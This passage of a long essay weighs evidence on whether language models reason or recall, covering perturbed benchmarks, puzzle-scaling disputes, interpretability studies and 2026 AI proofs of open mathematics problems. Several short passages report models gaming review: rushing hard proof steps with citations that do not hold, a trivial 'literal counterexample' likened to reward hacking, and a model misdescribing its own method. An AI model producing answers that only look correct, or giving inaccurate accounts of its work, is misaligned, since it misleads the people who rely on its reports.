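| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training text instead of reasoning formally. They were struck by how much a model's score varied between sets of 100 questions that differed only in names and numbers. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores across the 50 sets were about 15 points apart.

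This variation is weaker evidence than it looks. Phi-3.5-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.8 points for a solver with a fixed 82% chance of getting each question right. The drop from the original questions is also uncertain, because the original score comes from only 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated that score as exact in their significance test. They acknowledge that the drops aren't significant under a rival test that allows for error in both scores.

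*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only 8 of them performed significantly differently on the altered questions. Those questions also tended to contain larger whole numbers, which partly or fully explained the drop in several cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had dismissed this explanation because two of their models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

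The re-evaluation found several causes among the models with a robust drop. Some were poor at arithmetic, some lost track of which number belonged to which quantity, and some struggled with unfamiliar names and strict structural requirements at the same time. Only two seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data. GSM-Symbolic is therefore poor evidence that models in general had memorised GSM8K, though a few may have.

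### A sentence that changes nothing

The results in the last column of the table are harder to explain away. For these, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis (44 + 58 + 88). Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

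GPT-4o lost 32 points on such questions and o1-preview lost 15, drops too large to be due to chance. The researchers then showed models eight worked solutions to versions of the same question that had different numbers and no irrelevant statement. The models that were best at the ordinary questions still didn't recover, though some weaker ones improved a great deal.

School exercises rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need. A model trained on thousands of them could learn to use every number it sees, even though no rule of arithmetic requires that. But children might learn the same habit, and these results cover only models. Some of the questions can also plausibly be read in a second way. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The correct answer is $60, the difference between the full purchases, but the two o1 models answered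 $39, the difference for the items left after the donation.

Newer models seem to resist distractions better. *BrainBench* (2026) tested models on several types of trick question, including one overloaded with irrelevant details. GPT-4o mini got 40% of those right and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 93%. Scores within each type move in steps of about 7 points, so small differences mean little. The questions are also brainteasers, not altered school exercises.

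Progress on the other types was uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question about counting illusions correctly, but no model scored above 73% on questions with an unstated physical constraint. On questions that depend on a negation or an exception, scores ranged from 47% for GPT-5.4 with extended thinking to 73% for the much older GPT-4o mini. A competent person may also fall for trick questions, so these failures alone don't show whether the models were relying on recall or reading carelessly.

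### Puzzles that grow

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding disks makes the solution longer without changing the method, and n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on this puzzle and three others. These involve swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

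The researchers mainly compared models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with ordinary versions that answer directly. A simulator checked every move. On small puzzles the ordinary versions did as well or better, and on medium ones the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size both failed almost every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

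| Puzzle | Moves needed | Typical first wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | About 40 to 50 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | About 100 |
| River crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | About 4 |

Small errors compounding over a long solution explain only part of the collapse. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If it succeeded 94% of the time, it made a mistake about once in 500 moves, and at that rate it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle 60% of the time. But the models had largely collapsed by eight disks, where DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18% of attempts, so individual moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

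Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models failed at about the same sizes as before. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a method rather than finding one. The checkers puzzle is weaker evidence of this because its algorithm was to try every legal move and go back after a dead end, so a model following it would still have to search for the solution.

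Models may have been recalling solutions, since they failed on the river crossing even though its solution is far shorter than the eight-disk puzzle's. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so models had seen few solutions to imitate. Puzzles that models can't have read about, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3, test more directly whether models depend on recall.

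### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. The original study included river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are mathematically impossible, and counted models' failures on them as failures of reasoning. The researchers later dropped these cases. They argue that their conclusion still holds because most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

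Lawsen's other main objection is that models stop writing because the list of moves is too long. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk one 82,000, while the models could write about 64,000. That limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,600. Lawsen noticed this and suggested that models stop before they have to, citing one that said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early doesn't explain the wrong moves that the simulator found well before the end.

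He also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of listing its 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The test separates knowing the method from carrying it out move by move. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so their success doesn't show that they worked out the method themselves.

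*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument about length directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and giving it the current position with each request. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together struggled from four disks on, mostly making legal moves but going back and forth without ever finishing.

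On solvable river crossings, however, Gemini did well. It had little trouble with the small puzzles that use a boat for two, where the models in the original study had mostly failed, and it moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four. Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but the method is simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences work. Neither the length of a solution nor the number of pairs predicted whether Gemini would succeed.

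### Long calculations in 2026

Later models still fail at long calculations when they have to do every step without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems built from circuits, with depths of 15, 127 and 255. At depth 15, without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved six. The researchers report that accuracy collapsed at greater depths, and they ruled out failed requests as the cause. The depths are too far apart to show where the collapse begins.

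When the models could write and run code, both solved all ten of the shallow problems, and their performance fell much less at greater depths. Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools from their experiments because a model can reproduce a program for the Tower of Hanoi from memory. They accept that testing with tools is more informative when no ready-made program exists, which may be true of an unfamiliar circuit. A person working through 255 dependent steps would also want tools, such as pen and paper.

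The claim from 2025 that holds up best is therefore the narrow one that models without tools lose accuracy on long exact procedures well before they run out of space. This is evidence against the idea that a model that has learned a procedure will apply it reliably at any length, but we can learn little from it about how models reach their correct answers.

### A board inside a model that saw only moves

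In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built a small model, Othello-GPT, to study whether prediction alone can lead a network to represent what its text is about. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any line of the opponent's discs trapped between two of their own. The researchers trained the model on lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

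After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 moves. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, still almost always predicted legal moves in those games.

They then trained probes to determine the state of the board from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a list of moves. A probe is a small separate network, and these classified each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when given the activations of an untrained model, so most of the information came from what the model had learned.

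A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc as the opposite colour, then let the model continue. Its predicted moves nearly matched the legal moves for the altered board, differing by about 0.1 squares on average, compared with 2.7 without the change. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, for which the model can't have memorised any moves.

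The original probes had to be fairly complex, which left some doubt about whether they were computing part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of that doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the model records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. A probe for this distinction needs only a weighted sum of the activations.

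Othello-GPT is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a system trained only on form can't represent what the form describes. It is also a favourable case, because the game has exact rules and a small board, and the model was trained on millions of games and nothing else. A language model is trained on many subjects, some of them described badly or rarely, and may represent some of them well and others hardly at all.

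### How Claude adds and rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for similar structure in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with an approximate copy made of features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They could then trace which features led to an answer, and change some of them to check the trace.

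When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it uses two paths at once. One path estimates the result at around 92. The other works out the last digit, using what is in effect a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as taught in schools. It had probably learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and to do them in whatever way lowered its loss. So a model's account of its own method can be wrong even when its answer is right. Claude gave this account after answering, though, whereas a model that writes a chain of thought can use the intermediate results to reach its answer.

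The addition case also shows that a model can combine recall with working out. Claude recalls the last digit of 6 + 9, as most adults do, and combines it with an estimate to get a sum it may not have seen before. The same digit feature also became active when Claude was completing the year in a journal citation. The year was the journal's volume number plus a fixed starting year, but the text didn't mention addition, so a memorised list of sums written with plus signs wouldn't work.

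The rhyme study tested whether a model that writes one word at a time can plan ahead. Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before it wrote the first word of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, Claude wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", which doesn't rhyme.

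Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that next-token training can fail to teach a model to choose its goal first. The couplet shows that this failure isn't universal, at least when planning one line ahead. It doesn't show which part of training taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to plan, because the model was trained to predict text and then trained further. Othello-GPT is clearer evidence on this point because it was trained only to predict.

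Tracing features relies on a readable copy that only approximates the network, and Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In each case they published, they had found a mechanism they could describe, so these cases can't show how often Claude works in such an orderly way.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

Predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width involves a small arithmetic problem. Suppose earlier lines have at most 60 characters, the current line has 55, and the next word is "problem". A space and seven letters would bring the line to 63, so the model should predict a line break. It has to work out the line width, the current line's length and the next word's length, although its input is tokens rather than letters.

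In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. They found that the number of characters so far in the line corresponds to a position along a curve inside the network, and the line width to a position along another. Certain attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text, in effect rotate one curve to line up with the other when the end of the line is near. The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word.

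The curve lies in about six dimensions. A separate dimension for every possible count would need a hundred or more, and a single dimension would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart, according to *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. The researchers could also disrupt the count by inserting certain strings, such as a pair of @ signs, which drew the attention of the counting heads to the wrong place and made Claude misjudge where the line would end. So the mechanism does calculate, but unrelated details can disrupt it, as they did the models that subtracted the small kiwis.

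### Patchworks of rules

A model can produce a readable internal state using many narrow rules instead of one general procedure. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined how Othello-GPT updates its internal board and found many rules that each cover a few squares in a particular arrangement. One rule might handle a disc placed at the edge with two occupied squares beside it, and another the same arrangement one row down. A person would apply a single rule for flipping discs everywhere, but the model's narrow rules overlap enough that it nearly always gets the board right.

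*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar for sums. In Llama 3 8B and other open models, individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and each raised the probability of the answers that fit its pattern. No single neuron did the sum, but together they usually made the correct answer the most probable. Neurons like these can handle sums that aren't in the training text, but they may fail on numbers outside the ranges their patterns cover. This would fit the finding that larger numbers explain part of the drop on GSM-Symbolic.

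*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's predictions are consistent with a single underlying world. For example, if two lists of Othello moves lead to the same position, the model should allow the same moves after both. A model trained on random games did well on these tests, but one trained on championship games did not, although nearly all its moves were legal. Good players avoid most positions, so a model can learn less about the rules from their games.

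The same researchers trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns and found valid routes between new pairs of points. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' predictions, it contained streets that don't exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles. Forcing a detour at 1% of the turns cut one model's success rate from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

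The detours connect the evidence from altered problems with the evidence from models' inner workings. A model that has learned a patchwork of rules can pass any test that resembles its training data, then fail after a change that would hardly trouble someone with a map. The models did more than recall routes, because they found some that were not in their training data. How badly such a model fails depends on how much of the subject its training covered. Models trained on random walks through the city, which include streets a sensible driver would avoid, handled detours better than those trained on the shortest routes.

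### What reward training changes inside a model

Most of these studies examine a finished model or one trained only to predict. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compares models before and after further training, and so addresses whether rewards add anything. It identifies the attention heads that contributed most to a model's output on competition problems, and calls a head "emergent" if it was in this group after the further training but not before.

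Training models to imitate worked solutions produced many emergent attention heads, most of which stayed until the end of training. GRPO produced fewer, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. Park, Jeong and Kang conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of pathways the base model already has, which supports the sharpening hypothesis.

However, their method can't establish that a head was new. A head just below the cut-off before training and just above it afterwards would count as emergent, just as a rare solution can be missing from 128 attempts. They also traced the base and trained models on different openings to a solution, each typical of that model, so some heads may appear new only because the text was different.

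They tried to confirm the heads' role by switching some of them off in two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. In the smaller model, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the larger model, it rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. If the larger model's new reasoning took place in those heads, switching them off should have lowered its accuracy.

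## Results on problems with no published solution

A model that solves an open problem can't have copied the whole solution from its training text, because no solution existed. If a program then checks the proof, persuasive writing can't affect the verdict. In 2026 language models produced a series of such results in mathematics. These results bear on two of the tests of problem solving, which are whether answers are correct regardless of what a rater thinks and whether the model succeeds on new problems.

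A problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, it had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

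### What a proof checker establishes

Most of the formal proofs in the 2026 record use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or model writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. But authors can skip a step with the keyword "sorry" or add an assumption as an extra axiom, so anyone relying on a Lean proof needs to check for both.

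Lean will accept a correct proof that the primes below 20 add up to 77, and it will reject any argument that they add up to 78, however persuasively worded. But if someone carelessly defines a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself, the definition includes 1, and Lean will accept a valid proof that the "primes" below 20 add up to 78. A person still has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it depends on, with the question that mathematicians meant to ask.

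Until very recently, writing proofs in this form was extremely tedious, as Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. Models now do most of the translating, which leaves a second gap, because the model may translate an argument into a different one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a false proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code passed the check. Someone who knew only that the Lean version had passed might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

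### Problems kept off the internet

Mathematicians often prove a result months before they publish it. Such results make good test questions because somebody knows the answer but no training text contains it. In February, *First Proof* (2026) presented ten of these questions from its authors' own research and posted encrypted answers. Anyone could try the questions for a week before the answers were released. The organisers didn't grade the attempts or check how much people had helped the models, so the round gives no reliable score.

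The second round, in June, was a proper test, in which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three, built by academic teams, were harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and combine their work. Each system had up to 24 hours and no human help. The people who contributed the problems had proofs of at most eight pages, which they had kept off the internet. Several public models had already failed on all ten problems when given half an hour each. The organisers had also dropped two other candidate problems because the answers followed quickly from existing papers.

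Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions, with two or three reading each one without knowing which system had written it. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On two more, at least one attempt might have worked after substantial repairs by a person. No system made much progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. The count of seven combines the results of four systems, so a user of any one of them could expect fewer.

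On three problems, models found arguments that differed from the contributors' own. One of these arguments, about equations with random noise, impressed the referees. Three systems solved another problem by adapting a proof that the contributor had published for a similar question. Several solutions reused his terminology and labels line by line without citing him. The models could evidently do more than adapt a proof of a similar result, but they did best when they had one to adapt.

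The referees also found that solutions often covered routine steps in detail and then rushed through the hardest ones, citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. One would expect this from models rewarded partly for writing what looks like a proof, although human authors do it too. A hurried reader might well have passed some of these solutions, so the score of seven depends on how carefully the referees read.

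### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs. A 10 × 10 grid with the same spacing gives 180 pairs from 100 points. Erdős showed that a grid with carefully chosen spacing makes the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

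OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The model constructed sets of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, where ε is fixed and above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) presents a shorter proof that mathematicians checked, simplified and somewhat generalised. According to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then found an explicit exponent of 1.014114. Ignoring a constant factor, the gain over n is n^0.014114, which is about 1.2 for a million points and doesn't reach 10 until there are about 10⁷¹. The conjecture is still false, because it was about unlimited n. The best known upper limit is still proportional to n^(4/3), so the true maximum remains unknown.

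This result has had the most convincing check of any in this record, because people have understood the proof, rewritten it and improved on it.

Bloom, who reviewed the model's output, also tried to explain why it had succeeded. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* reproduces a summary of Bloom's explanation by the computer scientist Cal Newport. In this account, most people who worked on the problem believed, as Erdős did, that the conjecture was true, so they tried to prove it. The model instead looked for a counterexample by extending existing techniques. Bloom credits it with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of technical methods, and says that it often gets its most surprising results from approaches that people dismiss as not worth their time.

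The model disproved the conjecture by extending known techniques, which is how most mathematicians work, and a person who had disproved it this way would have solved the problem. Sceptics can fairly conclude from this that the model didn't invent a new kind of mathematics.

Another objection is that the result required no advance in models. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how the mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public, to reproduce the disproof. Ma told it that a disproof existed, asked for a few profound ideas, then asked it to develop one. The essay argues that OpenAI should have tested its earlier models on the problem before presenting the result as a sign of progress. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's work on reasoning, replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier.

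Ma's first hint was a large one, because the experts had mostly tried to prove a false statement. Even without that hint, the objection would only count against the claim that the newest model was special. If an older model can also find the proof, that is more evidence that language models can solve such problems.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

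On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a flow can break down in this way. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without bound while its energy stays finite. The official problem allows such a force, and a breakdown of this kind would settle it.

OpenAI used about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. The agents found the proof after 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* estimates that the computation cost $6–10 million.

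OpenAI's researchers directed the search. They tried the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of them. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. When agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. They also had Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. By OpenAI's account, these later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so the researchers didn't supply the mathematics.

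Other mathematicians had already done much of the work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how to combine an infinite series of well-behaved flows, or "layers", into one that breaks down. But the combined flow needed a force that wasn't smooth, so their result didn't solve the official problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the remaining step was to make the force smooth, and that OpenAI's agents appear to have done this. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

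Even with so many agents, the model can't have succeeded by guessing alone, as a rough calculation shows. If a written proof takes 200,000 tokens, the agents could have written 650,000 complete proofs with 130 billion tokens. That would be plenty for the earlier ten-step problem, which a model solves once in about 170,000 attempts, but a problem with twenty steps of the same difficulty would take about 29 billion. A 166-page proof must need many more than twenty choices, so the agents had to recognise useful partial results and build on them. They couldn't rely on Lean to find the useful ones, because it confirms only that a result is true.

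#### Where the proof stands

According to NPR, the Lean code compiles and mathematicians generally believe that the result is correct, but they have found the written proof almost unreadable. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of it. He and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a statement complaining that the aims of AI companies and mathematicians no longer matched. Their complaint is about the purpose of mathematics, and a proof can solve a problem even if it is unpleasant to read.

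The Clay Institute has not accepted the proof. Its rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

Bastounis and colleagues found that the written proof differs from the Lean code. One difference is in a lemma about solving an equation for an unknown function, given another function F. The proof splits F into waves of different frequencies. If F has s bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most about |k|^(−s). Solving the equation multiplies this bound by about |k|, and taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies it by about |k|^m. The written lemma assumes that F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, so the terms shrink like |k|^(−3). The number of waves with frequency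 near K grows in proportion to K, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/K², which is finite.

The Lean code assumes m + 5 bounded derivatives and gets terms that shrink like |k|^(−4). It therefore proves a weaker lemma than the paper claims, but that lemma is enough to prove the final theorem in Lean. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different argument.

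Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code supports the theorem but not the paper's proof of it, so the paper needs ordinary peer review. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen himself thinks the code reflects a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the mismatch between the code and the paper matters a great deal to anyone who wants to learn from the paper, but it hardly weakens the evidence that the system solved the problem.

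#### The dispute over unpublished work

The rumour that OpenAI heard turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent most of a year on closely related problems with the help of several AI models, and had put all their drafts into Codex. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions and got no answer. Scientific American reports that he also alleges OpenAI turned to the role of the external force only after hearing about their work.

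OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of this work before it was public. It says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. It also points out that the two groups proved different results about fluids without viscosity, since Buckmaster and Alpöge's requires an external force and OpenAI's doesn't.

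Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's training data. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents can't have copied the whole proof, because he and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. But the agents could have gained a hint about which direction to take, and that could help a great deal in a search this large.

### Counting the failures

After the unit distance result, Marcus complained that OpenAI had published "a numerator but not a denominator". A company that tries thousands of problems and announces one success gives a misleading picture of how often its models succeed.

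OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released in October, presents results from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published 722 manuscripts, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate, because OpenAI published the results it considered significant and a family needn't correspond to one problem.

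Most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time. The exceptions include two of the most striking claims: a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects, and a result about the Riemann zeta function. The manuscript on the zeta function claims to rule out zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, which is unproven, implies that there are none with real part above 1/2.

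Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that some of the others may contain errors. When OpenAI released the manuscripts, outside mathematicians had not confirmed the main claims. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release, had not endorsed them either, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

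OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it published neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, said people should treat that claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. His doubt is about how easily the model found its proofs, and the number of prompts doesn't affect whether a Lean proof is valid.

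Researchers outside the AI companies have tried to avoid the selection problem. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, drew 200 of the papers at random, and took one conjecture from each. They gave these to three OpenAI models in turn, passing on to each later model only the conjectures still unresolved, along with the earlier attempts.

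| Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Typical cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, and 84% of these answers passed review by a new copy of the model that wrote them. Jenne and colleagues didn't ask experts to check the answers. A model may well miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, so the pass rate measures acceptance more than correctness.

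Many of the successes were also easy. Of the first two models' counterexamples that passed review, a model classified about 60% as ones any specialist would try. Some exploited the lack of a condition that the conjecture's authors had probably taken for granted. One was a graph with a single point, which the model that produced it labelled a "literal counterexample". This is close to reward hacking, and Lean wouldn't catch it, because a conjecture with a missing condition is false as written.

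GPT-6 Astra Pro was given only the conjectures that the other two models had failed on, and its counterexamples typically needed more inventive changes to known examples or longer arguments. So the ability isn't confined to a few problems that a company picked for an announcement. But a random conjecture from a recent paper is a much easier test than one that experts have worked on for 80 years, and we can't tell from this sample how often models solve the harder kind.

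### The claims of 26 October

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October and arranged a different kind of review for each, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*.

OpenAI released the first proof, which is about how waves spread, for mathematicians to examine. OpenAI says the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture is about the smallest region in which a thin needle can turn to point in every direction.

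The second result is about the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis states that the worst-case time must still grow exponentially with n. OpenAI published an algorithm that it says is faster than this. The Lean version confirms a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper claims, but this bound still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, took on the independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT.

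The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part. It gave the material to a committee of five physicists, who kept most of it private while they studied it.

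Lean could not check whether the formal theorem matched the one announced, so the committee had to do this by hand. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote on 3 November that they were checking whether the formal definitions and statements matched the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied. In a statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI's first formal theorem had been slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They had formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed. As with the careless definition of a prime, Lean had correctly checked the theorem it was given, but people had to notice that the theorem was weaker than the one announced.

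The committee also found that the proof didn't properly credit earlier work it relies on. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* traces the proof's techniques to Tadeusz Balaban's work in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. He called the result a very important milestone, but he expects the mass gap to remain unsolved for a long time because there is no comparable starting point for it.

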